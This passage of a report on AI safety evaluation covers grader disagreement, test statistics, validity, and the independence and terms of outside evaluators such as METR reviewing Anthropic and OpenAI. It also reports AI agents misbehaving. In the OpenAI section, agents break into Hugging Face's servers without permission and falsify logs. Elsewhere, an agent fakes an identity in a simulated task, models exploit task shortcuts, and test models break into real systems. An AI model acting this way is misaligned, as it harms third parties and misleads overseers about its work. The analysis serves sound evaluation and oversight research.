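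Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm. The HarmBench filter missed 16 of the Llama 3 answers that the researcher considered harmful, and 14 of these involved misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two filters flagged it for violence, while other graders treated it as a joke. Some of the disagreement also came from errors. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, nearly all of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

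The other six graders scored the two models within one percentage point of each other. All eight also scored a second attack, which disables a model's tendency to refuse, as far more effective than the first. So automated graders can detect a large difference, even if they can't reliably rank models whose failure rates are a few points apart. The study used old models and one person's judgement as its reference, so its exact percentages may not apply to newer systems.

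Overall agreement makes graders look more consistent than they are. All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers (89%), but 918 of these were answers they all considered harmless. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had marked as harmful, the kind a safety test is meant to find.

AI graders agree more about obvious harm than about bad advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI models rate 300 questions, on matters such as financial advice, as safe, unsafe or somewhere in between. One model rated 13% of them safe and another 81%. On questions about violence and other crimes, each model rated fewer than 10% safe.

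The graders also assessed a chatbot's answers to these questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that an AI is the wrong source for it. Both this policy and allowing the advice with a warning are defensible.

In the third joint exercise, people also marked the agents' behaviour, and two AI graders disagreed with them on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient. In some cases an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask for more details, which people marked as a failure and a grader marked as a pass. People sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example on whether an agent should remove a patient's personal details before sending data to a doctor. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) give such differences of opinion as one reason for a further joint study of agents that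 leak data in ordinary use.

Even a grader with the same accuracy on every model can create a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, and a grader that is right about 80% of each system's answers. The grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. In 100 answers from each, the errors work out as follows:

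| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers the grader catches, out of 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers it wrongly flags, out of 50 | 8 | 15 |
| Reported failure rate | 46% | 60% |

An evaluator can correct for this by having people mark a sample of each system's answers. If the grader catches 76% of the harmful answers in System A's sample and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the true failure rate is (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50%. The same calculation for System B gives (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), which is also 50%. The sample has to come from the system being tested, because a grader's error rates may differ between models. It also has to be large enough to contain a reasonable number of harmful answers.

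### How many prompts a verdict needs

Two evaluators can also disagree by chance. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 200 prompts, a failure rate of 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 8%. A second evaluator using 200 different prompts could easily get 3% or 7%, even if neither evaluator made a mistake.

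Comparing two models takes many more prompts. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 4%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an evaluator needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number if they tend to fail on the same ones. Asking the same 200 prompts many times doesn't solve the problem, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in which prompts the evaluator chose.

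By this measure, AILuminate has enough hidden prompts to compare models overall, but only about 1,000 per language for each kind of hazard. The third joint exercise had 156 tasks per language. With that many tasks, a pass rate near 46%, one model's average, has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

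Rare dangers are even harder to test for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what an evaluator can conclude from a test with no failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has just under a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, so passing all 299 is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 prompts, and few evaluators could write that many good ones about biological weapons.

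Skilled attackers can provide better evidence with less testing. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that getting equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful output. But if the campaign also broke 90% of safe models, its results would give no evidence about whether a model is safe.

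To judge a red-teaming firm, a buyer needs to know how much more often its attacks succeed against unsafe models than against safe ones. The firm's overall success rate doesn't show this. The buyer could measure the difference by having the firm test copies of a system, some with planted faults and some without, but few public results include this figure.

### When all the tests agree and are wrong

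Evaluators could fix all of these problems and still agree on wrong results. OpenAI's Moderation filter has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful answers it missed in Wan and colleagues' study were responses to requests for misinformation. If every evaluator adopted that filter, their results would be more consistent, but they would all miss the same misinformation.

Perfect consistency can be a bad sign. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-Mini judged the safety of advice it had written itself. Its verdicts were the same in all six languages, apparently because it gave every answer the same verdict.

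Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure broad qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that lacked a clear, agreed definition, and only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. The review covered research benchmarks, so commercial tests could be better, but vendors often build on this research.

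*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical that combining many tests cancels out their flaws, because people tend to create certain kinds of benchmarks and the results aren't very independent. Wan and colleagues' review supports this for red-teaming. Of the 76 papers, 53 reused an existing list of risks, and many used the same datasets and filters. Papers that use the same filter, such as Meta's popular Llama Guard, are not independent checks on what counts as harmful.

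Developers can also learn to pass a fixed test. Manheim observes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that later models have often seen the questions, or even the right answers, from tests of earlier models. Scores then rise more than the ability or safety the test was meant to measure.

Public rankings allow a subtler kind of selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Private testing can help a company find its best version, so some of the benefit could have been real. But part of the winning version's lead would probably be luck, as in the earlier example of publishing the best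 of several scores.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to realise that its environment was simulated. In one, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then warned that such simulations should be used responsibly. The agent might have refused to do this in a real government office. A model could also behave better in a test than in real use, so recognising the test can make it look either more or less dangerous than it is.

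Adding more unrealistic prompts won't help if the model recognises them all as tests. Seah and colleagues recommend making tasks and tools more realistic, for example by copying the commands a real website accepts. This should also reduce failures that have nothing to do with safety. Making tests realistic would take more work as models get better at noticing small mistakes.

### One shared test or several

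A single test run by one organisation would remove many of the differences between evaluators. Developers couldn't choose the most flattering setup or grader, and the organisation could afford more prompts than most vendors can and keep them secret. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced something like this for certain areas of AI performance, with "exclusive data" that developers won't have seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

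*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run the tests whose results developers now report themselves. If a developer wanted to use its own tools, the organisation would run the test with and without them and publish both scores. The post acknowledges that developers may have little reason to agree, since the current confusion lets each of them announce impressive numbers, and suggests that large customers could insist on independent testing.

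The network of government institutes is trying a less centralised approach. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers the choice of benchmarks, model settings, scoring and records. The guidance is meant to make separate evaluations easier to compare, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It would help evaluators notice when their choices differ, but it wouldn't give them the same prompts or definition of harm.

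Whoever runs a shared test would have considerable power over what counts as safe. In the third joint exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks and marked the Kiswahili results, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models. They argue that contributing to a test is different from having authority over it. If one institute or company controlled the only recognised test, countries and customers with different concerns could find it hard to check whether the test covered those concerns.

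Having several tests is also the best protection against blind spots, provided the tests are really different. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models will get past all three. If the tests share prompts and graders, the figure could stay close to 20%. Extra tests also hold back more safe models. If each test wrongly fails 10% of safe models, independently of the others, and a developer has to pass all three, 27% of safe models will be held back.

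A customer choosing between models needs a shared test with a fixed setup, while an evaluator trying to discover whether a model is dangerous should be free to use whatever setup or attack works best. Buyers could ask for both kinds of testing, and firms could then compete to find serious failures that the shared test missed. Evaluators wouldn't need to agree on a method for this, because a firm that finds such a failure can show others how to reproduce it.

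## Case reports from outside evaluations of frontier developers

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test whether an unreleased model is dangerous, and usually to publish the findings. The fullest public record of how this works comes from METR. During 2026, it reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk and took part in an investigation inside OpenAI. It also published the terms of its work, so outsiders can see what each company controlled.

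### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it.

Part of that evidence was a survey on how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, which suggested that the model couldn't do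 the research.

In October METR reviewed a different claim, that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

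They thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

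The reason the risk was low matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe happens only if a model is capable of causing one (a 2% chance), it tries to (50%), and the safeguards fail (50%). The risk is then 0.5%. If the next model has a 60% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 15%. A certifier would have recorded a pass in both May and October, and a customer who saw only the passes would have missed METR's doubts about the evidence.

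METR had far more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on this access and again concluded that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

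Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the main assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

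Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sincere, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so a second expert opinion would have been especially useful. The October review had shallower evidence but appeared without redactions, so deeper access didn't give the public more to check.

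### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together without permission and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they could see during a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

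OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and collected data they asked for. Platformer points out that no law required this. The resulting 91-page report is full of embarrassing detail about how OpenAI's agents had behaved, so the company evidently didn't use its right to redact non-public information to hide the worst of it. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

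The agreed scope protected OpenAI more than the redactions did. The researchers had seven questions to answer, mostly about a single week. They didn't examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to fix. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. The researchers didn't examine why it took that long, because they were investigating OpenAI's agents rather than the company. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which the three researchers didn't see before publication and didn't check.

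The three investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in API credits for its models and raised its usual limits on how fast they could use them. They couldn't have read all the data in the time available, so they needed AI models to help analyse it. They therefore depended on the company they were investigating for evidence, office space and much of their computing power.

METR could have paid for the credits itself, since $400,000 is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments it had raised in six months. A small evaluator that couldn't afford them might have had to read far fewer transcripts. Paying wouldn't have entirely removed METR's dependence on OpenAI, which would still have controlled access to the data and might not have allowed it to leave the company's systems.

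Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, although only on a small scale. An outside evaluator therefore can't assume a log is accurate just because the company hands it over honestly.

Preparing evidence for outside evaluators can reveal problems even before they read it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some, and found a fourth case among them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

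### Three dismissals and a disputed reason

Evaluators also learn from the developer's employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

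OpenAI gives a different account, saying an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It described a "breach of trust" but didn't say publicly what information was involved. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. The researchers said in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

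Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared and what the policies said. A company may reasonably punish an employee who reveals trade secrets, even to an evaluator it has invited in. But employees who don't know exactly what they're allowed to share will tend to say less. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

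Developers could reduce the problem by stating in the evaluator's contract which employees may speak to the evaluator and about what. They could also let employees speak freely to the evaluator and remove confidential details only from the published report. The evaluator would then know what was missing, which it can't when employees are too worried to start a conversation.

### Who funds the evaluators

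METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it still needs cooperation from the companies it tests, as do evaluators funded by fees or public money.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access, often with free use of models |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Clients, including Anthropic | Access and further contracts |
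| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Access, especially before release |

Free access to models can be worth a lot of money. The Stack reports that a METR researcher accidentally exposed a key to the organisation's model account in March 2026, and that outsiders used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice, partly because it wasn't paying for them. This was mainly a security lapse, but it also gives some idea of what a donor-funded evaluator might have to spend if developers stopped providing free access.

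Donations create less pressure to please a particular developer than fees do, but donors can have their own views about which dangers matter. Government funding avoids both problems, but ministers can cut a budget or may want good relations with a large technology company. An evaluator funded by several kinds of source would be harder for any one of them to influence.

Independence doesn't guarantee competence, either. All four of Anthropic's break-ins occurred in tests built by the same outside evaluation partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. If many developers had used that partner's test setup, they could all have had the same accident. The UK institute has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in its own testing of an Anthropic model, so public funding doesn't prevent accidents.

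### Personal ties and the small pool of experts

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that under the same rules METR might have to withdraw.

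One reply is that very few people can do this work. Someone who understands how frontier models are trained, and how they might deceive an evaluator, has probably worked at a developer or with people who do. Strict independence rules could exclude these people and leave a developer with evaluators who are easy to mislead.

The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and AIUC, along with Gabriel Weil, the critic of paid verifiers. So some of the people proposing rules for auditors work for organisations that might have to follow them. That is hard to avoid in such a small, new profession, and it is better for them to propose rules in public than for people who have never evaluated a model to write them.

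These ties can be harmful even though the shortage of experts explains them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. It also suggests consortia, which would let outsiders such as accountants or hospital safety inspectors work with experts on frontier models. The outsiders might ask questions that insiders would consider settled.

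Shared beliefs could also affect which dangers an evaluator looks for. METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt with automated research and misalignment, both central worries among people who fear that humans will lose control of AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audits also cover misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. METR can reasonably specialise, but if it is the only outsider with deep access, risks outside its specialities may receive no outside scrutiny.

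METR's published conclusions aren't enough to establish whether its ties to Anthropic have made it lenient. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time. That may be leniency, or the risk may have been low. But it also severely criticised Anthropic's evidence. A fair test would give the same evidence to evaluators without those ties and compare their judgements with METR's.

### AI Assurance Levels

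When an evaluator says that a risk is low, readers need to know how thoroughly it investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, so a developer could get a very bad report from an audit with a high AAL.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
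|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system | The peak of existing practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
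| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The top level is difficult because the auditor has to know that the company has left nothing out. Reading every training record the company supplies isn't enough if the company could have trained another model on computers it didn't mention. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials to make the two highest levels practical.

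METR's October review would probably rank low on this scale, because the reviewers read a company document and tested nothing themselves. Its later assessment at Anthropic had more of the access that AAL-2 requires, but it focused on one subject instead of the whole company. If both reports had included a level, readers could have seen that METR's two statements about low risk rested on very different amounts of evidence.

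*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. This rule would suit the October review, whose conclusion depended mainly on what the July models couldn't do. That conclusion should lapse when Anthropic starts using a much more capable model.

Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that auditors have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

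Her argument bears on whether evaluators can agree on a method. Rival companies find it socially and legally hard to share safety techniques in private, so they learn about each other's work mostly from public information. If an evaluator publishes how one company monitors its agents and what the monitoring misses, others can try the same approach and improve on it. Outside scientists can also judge the evaluator's work, which makes it harder for developers to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

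The two proposals are easier to combine than Cotra's criticism suggests. An auditor could check questions that already have clear answers, such as whether a company followed its own security policy, while investigators worked on questions that nobody yet knows how to test. Redaction is a bigger obstacle. Even in the OpenAI report, which Cotra considers fairly transparent, the investigators described their methods in an appendix but didn't publish their prompts or code. At Anthropic, METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

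### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works at a developer for months can notice things that nobody thought to mention, while one who visits for six days has to work out quickly what to ask for. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared these outsiders to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

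Anthropic began its arrangement with METR the following month. The six METR staff have company computers, a workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic gave up the veto over publication that it had held for the October review but kept the right to redact.

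Gyges objects to the comparison with banks because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job. The objection is right about authority, since METR can't order a company to delay a model, and a developer that disliked its findings could end the arrangement. But ending it soon after a critical report would attract attention, which gives the developer some reason not to do so as long as METR can say publicly that it has lost access.

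Anthropic says its evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial part of this standard, but an evaluator that uses a developer's computers, offices and models depends on that developer operationally to some extent. Paid firms have a harder time meeting the standard, especially start-ups with only one or two frontier developers as clients.

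Anthropic also says it prefers embedded evaluators to publishing more itself because some of the relevant information could help attackers, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see all of this information and tell the public what they conclude. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it requires the public to trust the evaluators' judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid.

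Working side by side could also make evaluators more sympathetic to the people they evaluate. In a study by Short and colleagues, factory inspectors found fewer violations when someone on the team had been to the factory before. Rotating some of METR's six staff each year would help reduce this risk.

OpenAI has promised to let outside safety monitors in too, and the three dismissed researchers urged it in their letter to keep that promise. To judge the promise, outsiders would need to know who chooses the monitors, what they may publish and whether OpenAI can dismiss them for what they find.

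### A common fund

A pooled fund would let developers pay for evaluations without each paying its own evaluator. An evaluator that earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer, could lose 40% of its income by offending that developer. If the $10 million instead came from a fund that five developers paid into equally, and the fund spread any loss evenly among its evaluators, one developer leaving in protest would reduce the evaluator's income by at most 20%.

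Contributions would have to be binding for several years, or the largest contributors could still threaten to leave. The fund would also need to choose the evaluator itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or lenient evaluators would still get more work.

Anthropic, a likely contributor to pooled funding, has said that pooled or government funding would be better than its current arrangement with Accenture. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that philanthropists, investors and insurers join AI companies in paying for public assessments of the auditors. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

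Even a well-run fund couldn't force a developer to give evaluators access. METR already works without developers' money, but OpenAI still decided what it could examine, and Anthropic decided what it could publish. A fund could make access a condition of membership, with standard terms on scope and redaction, but a developer that disliked those terms might not join. Only a law, or customers who refused to buy from companies outside the fund, could put much pressure on such a developer.

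### Whether this is a market

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot included most of the leading American developers but only one evaluator, which didn't sell its services to any of them. Economists' models of competing testers assume that clients can choose among several testers and that testers want their fees, and neither assumption fits METR's work very well.

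Even when no money changes hands, a developer offers access in exchange for credibility that it can't produce for itself. If several evaluators wanted the same access, they could compete for it by accepting a narrower scope or giving the developer broader redaction rights. This would be a race to the bottom, and readers might not notice unless every report stated its terms.

So far, Anthropic's terms have become less restrictive, going from a veto in the October review to redaction rights only. But this change came after a summer of alarming incidents, when developers badly needed to look trustworthy, and it involves only one company and one evaluator. The terms could get worse once public attention fades.

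Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with several other evaluators, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would bring new skills and make it easier to compare judgements. They would also give developers more opportunity to pick a lenient one, so standard terms of engagement would become more important.

METR may standardize some practices just because several developers use it as an evaluator. Its reports on Anthropic, OpenAI and the group of four all open with a statement about redactions, so readers can tell whether a company removed anything important. Other evaluators could copy this with little effort, and a developer that had accepted it from METR would find it awkward to refuse. Agreeing on how to judge the evidence will take longer, particularly while developers keep so much of it confidential.

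## The written standards competing for adoption

Governments, developers, evaluators, standards bodies and an insurance start-up have all written rules for testing AI, so other evaluators don't have to learn METR's practices from its reports. A company can follow several sets of rules at once, but they differ in who pays the people who write them and in how much they let the tester decide.

### Instructions for running a test

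The international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the United States, the UK, Kenya and the EU, wrote its guidance with public money. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. It is voluntary and only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of who follows it.

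Some of the rules in *Best Practice*, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, are quite specific. The network recommends tuning the instructions on one set of questions and taking the final score from another, to avoid rewarding a lucky wording. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the score, though it says very large benchmarks don't need such a big tuning set. On a benchmark with 200 questions, this split might leave 50 for the score, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

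It also recommends that evaluators score every model in the same way, but lets them vary the instructions and settings when testing the best a model can do. Two evaluators could follow the guidance and still disagree, as the British and American institutes did on the reading test.

The larger gap is that the guidance deals mainly with automated tests of ability and leaves out red-teaming, AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI reports that the network's members also haven't agreed on how flexible report templates should be or which checks an evaluator with little money should do first. It also reports that Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods but would withhold details such as biological weapons datasets and jailbreaks.

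UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* is stricter. It requires people who submit tests to the institute to prove, with an Inspect log, that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one task in each category. This is a sensible rule for safety testing, because a task made impossible by a missing file would make every model look harmless.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers agent testing in more detail. It asks evaluators to choose which of three claims to support: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards resist attack. Comparing models requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, while testing safeguards requires the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could carry out.

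The token budget can greatly affect a test's score. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound and consider reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, a success costs about $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

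Evaluators also have to check that a model completed each task as intended. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator who skipped this check could use the same tasks and, in good faith, report an estimate more than twice as high.

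OpenAI pays the people who wrote the playbook and sells the models under test, so its choices deserve some suspicion. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex, its own coding agent. This is a reasonable minimum, because many users will rely on Codex and a simpler setup could miss dangerous abilities. OpenAI also suggests using Codex's open-source version as a shared setup for comparing different companies' coding agents. That could favour OpenAI's models in a ranking, and in a test for dangerous abilities it could make a rival's model look safer than it is.

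Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have used some of the access the playbook describes, including records of the models' reasoning. The playbook doesn't specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, which was the subject of METR's October review of Anthropic.

### Rules about the evaluator

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that the leading developers support. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes why member companies bring in outsiders. Some outsiders check the developer's work by rerunning its tests or judging whether the evidence supports its conclusion. Others use their own methods, and some supply expertise that the developer lacks. For example, a biologist might judge whether a test measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology.

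Developers would find the Frontier Model Forum's report easy to accept, because it lets them choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. The Forum says the report describes current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards". The Forum also admits that the lack of technical standards makes evaluators' results difficult to compare.

AEF-1, by contrast, sets conditions that an outside evaluation has to meet. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to December 2025 and says that Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, founded and chairs the forum. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on independence, access and transparency, and says that METR staff contributed to it. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's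 members have grown with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in extreme risks from AI.

An evaluator using AEF-1 fills in a checklist for readers. METR filled one in for its report on four frontier developers and another for its assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

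*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in the checklist. The employment question covers only current jobs, so an evaluator who left the developer last month or hopes to join it can answer "no". In the Anthropic assessment, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer was still "no". METR itself disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer wouldn't have known about them. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

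A 48-month rule would apply to many people in a field this small, but it would be an easy improvement because they would only have to disclose their old jobs, not withdraw. AEF-1 does have a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which an evaluator could read as covering a recent job. But a careless or evasive evaluator can answer the specific questions truthfully and disclose nothing more.

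AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had taken an investment from Anthropic the year before. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If a competitor did control an evaluator, the evaluation would more likely be too harsh than too lenient, which would be unfair to the developer but less dangerous for everyone else.

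A checklist can't easily deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. METR acknowledges that this affected its report on the four developers. It let companies withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but METR says its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions. Readers can't learn from a completed checklist how the report would have read without that need.

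The AI Evaluator Forum's later rules for evaluators working inside a developer, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), are stricter in some ways. Under these rules, developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Developers should also host several evaluators and let them report disagreements. A consultancy that red-teamed a developer's models while selling it other services on a large scale would break the rule against other significant business.

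### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations, not to individual models. National standards bodies send experts to the committee that wrote it, and the experts' employers generally pay them. Organisations of any size can use the standard, and Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud hold certificates.

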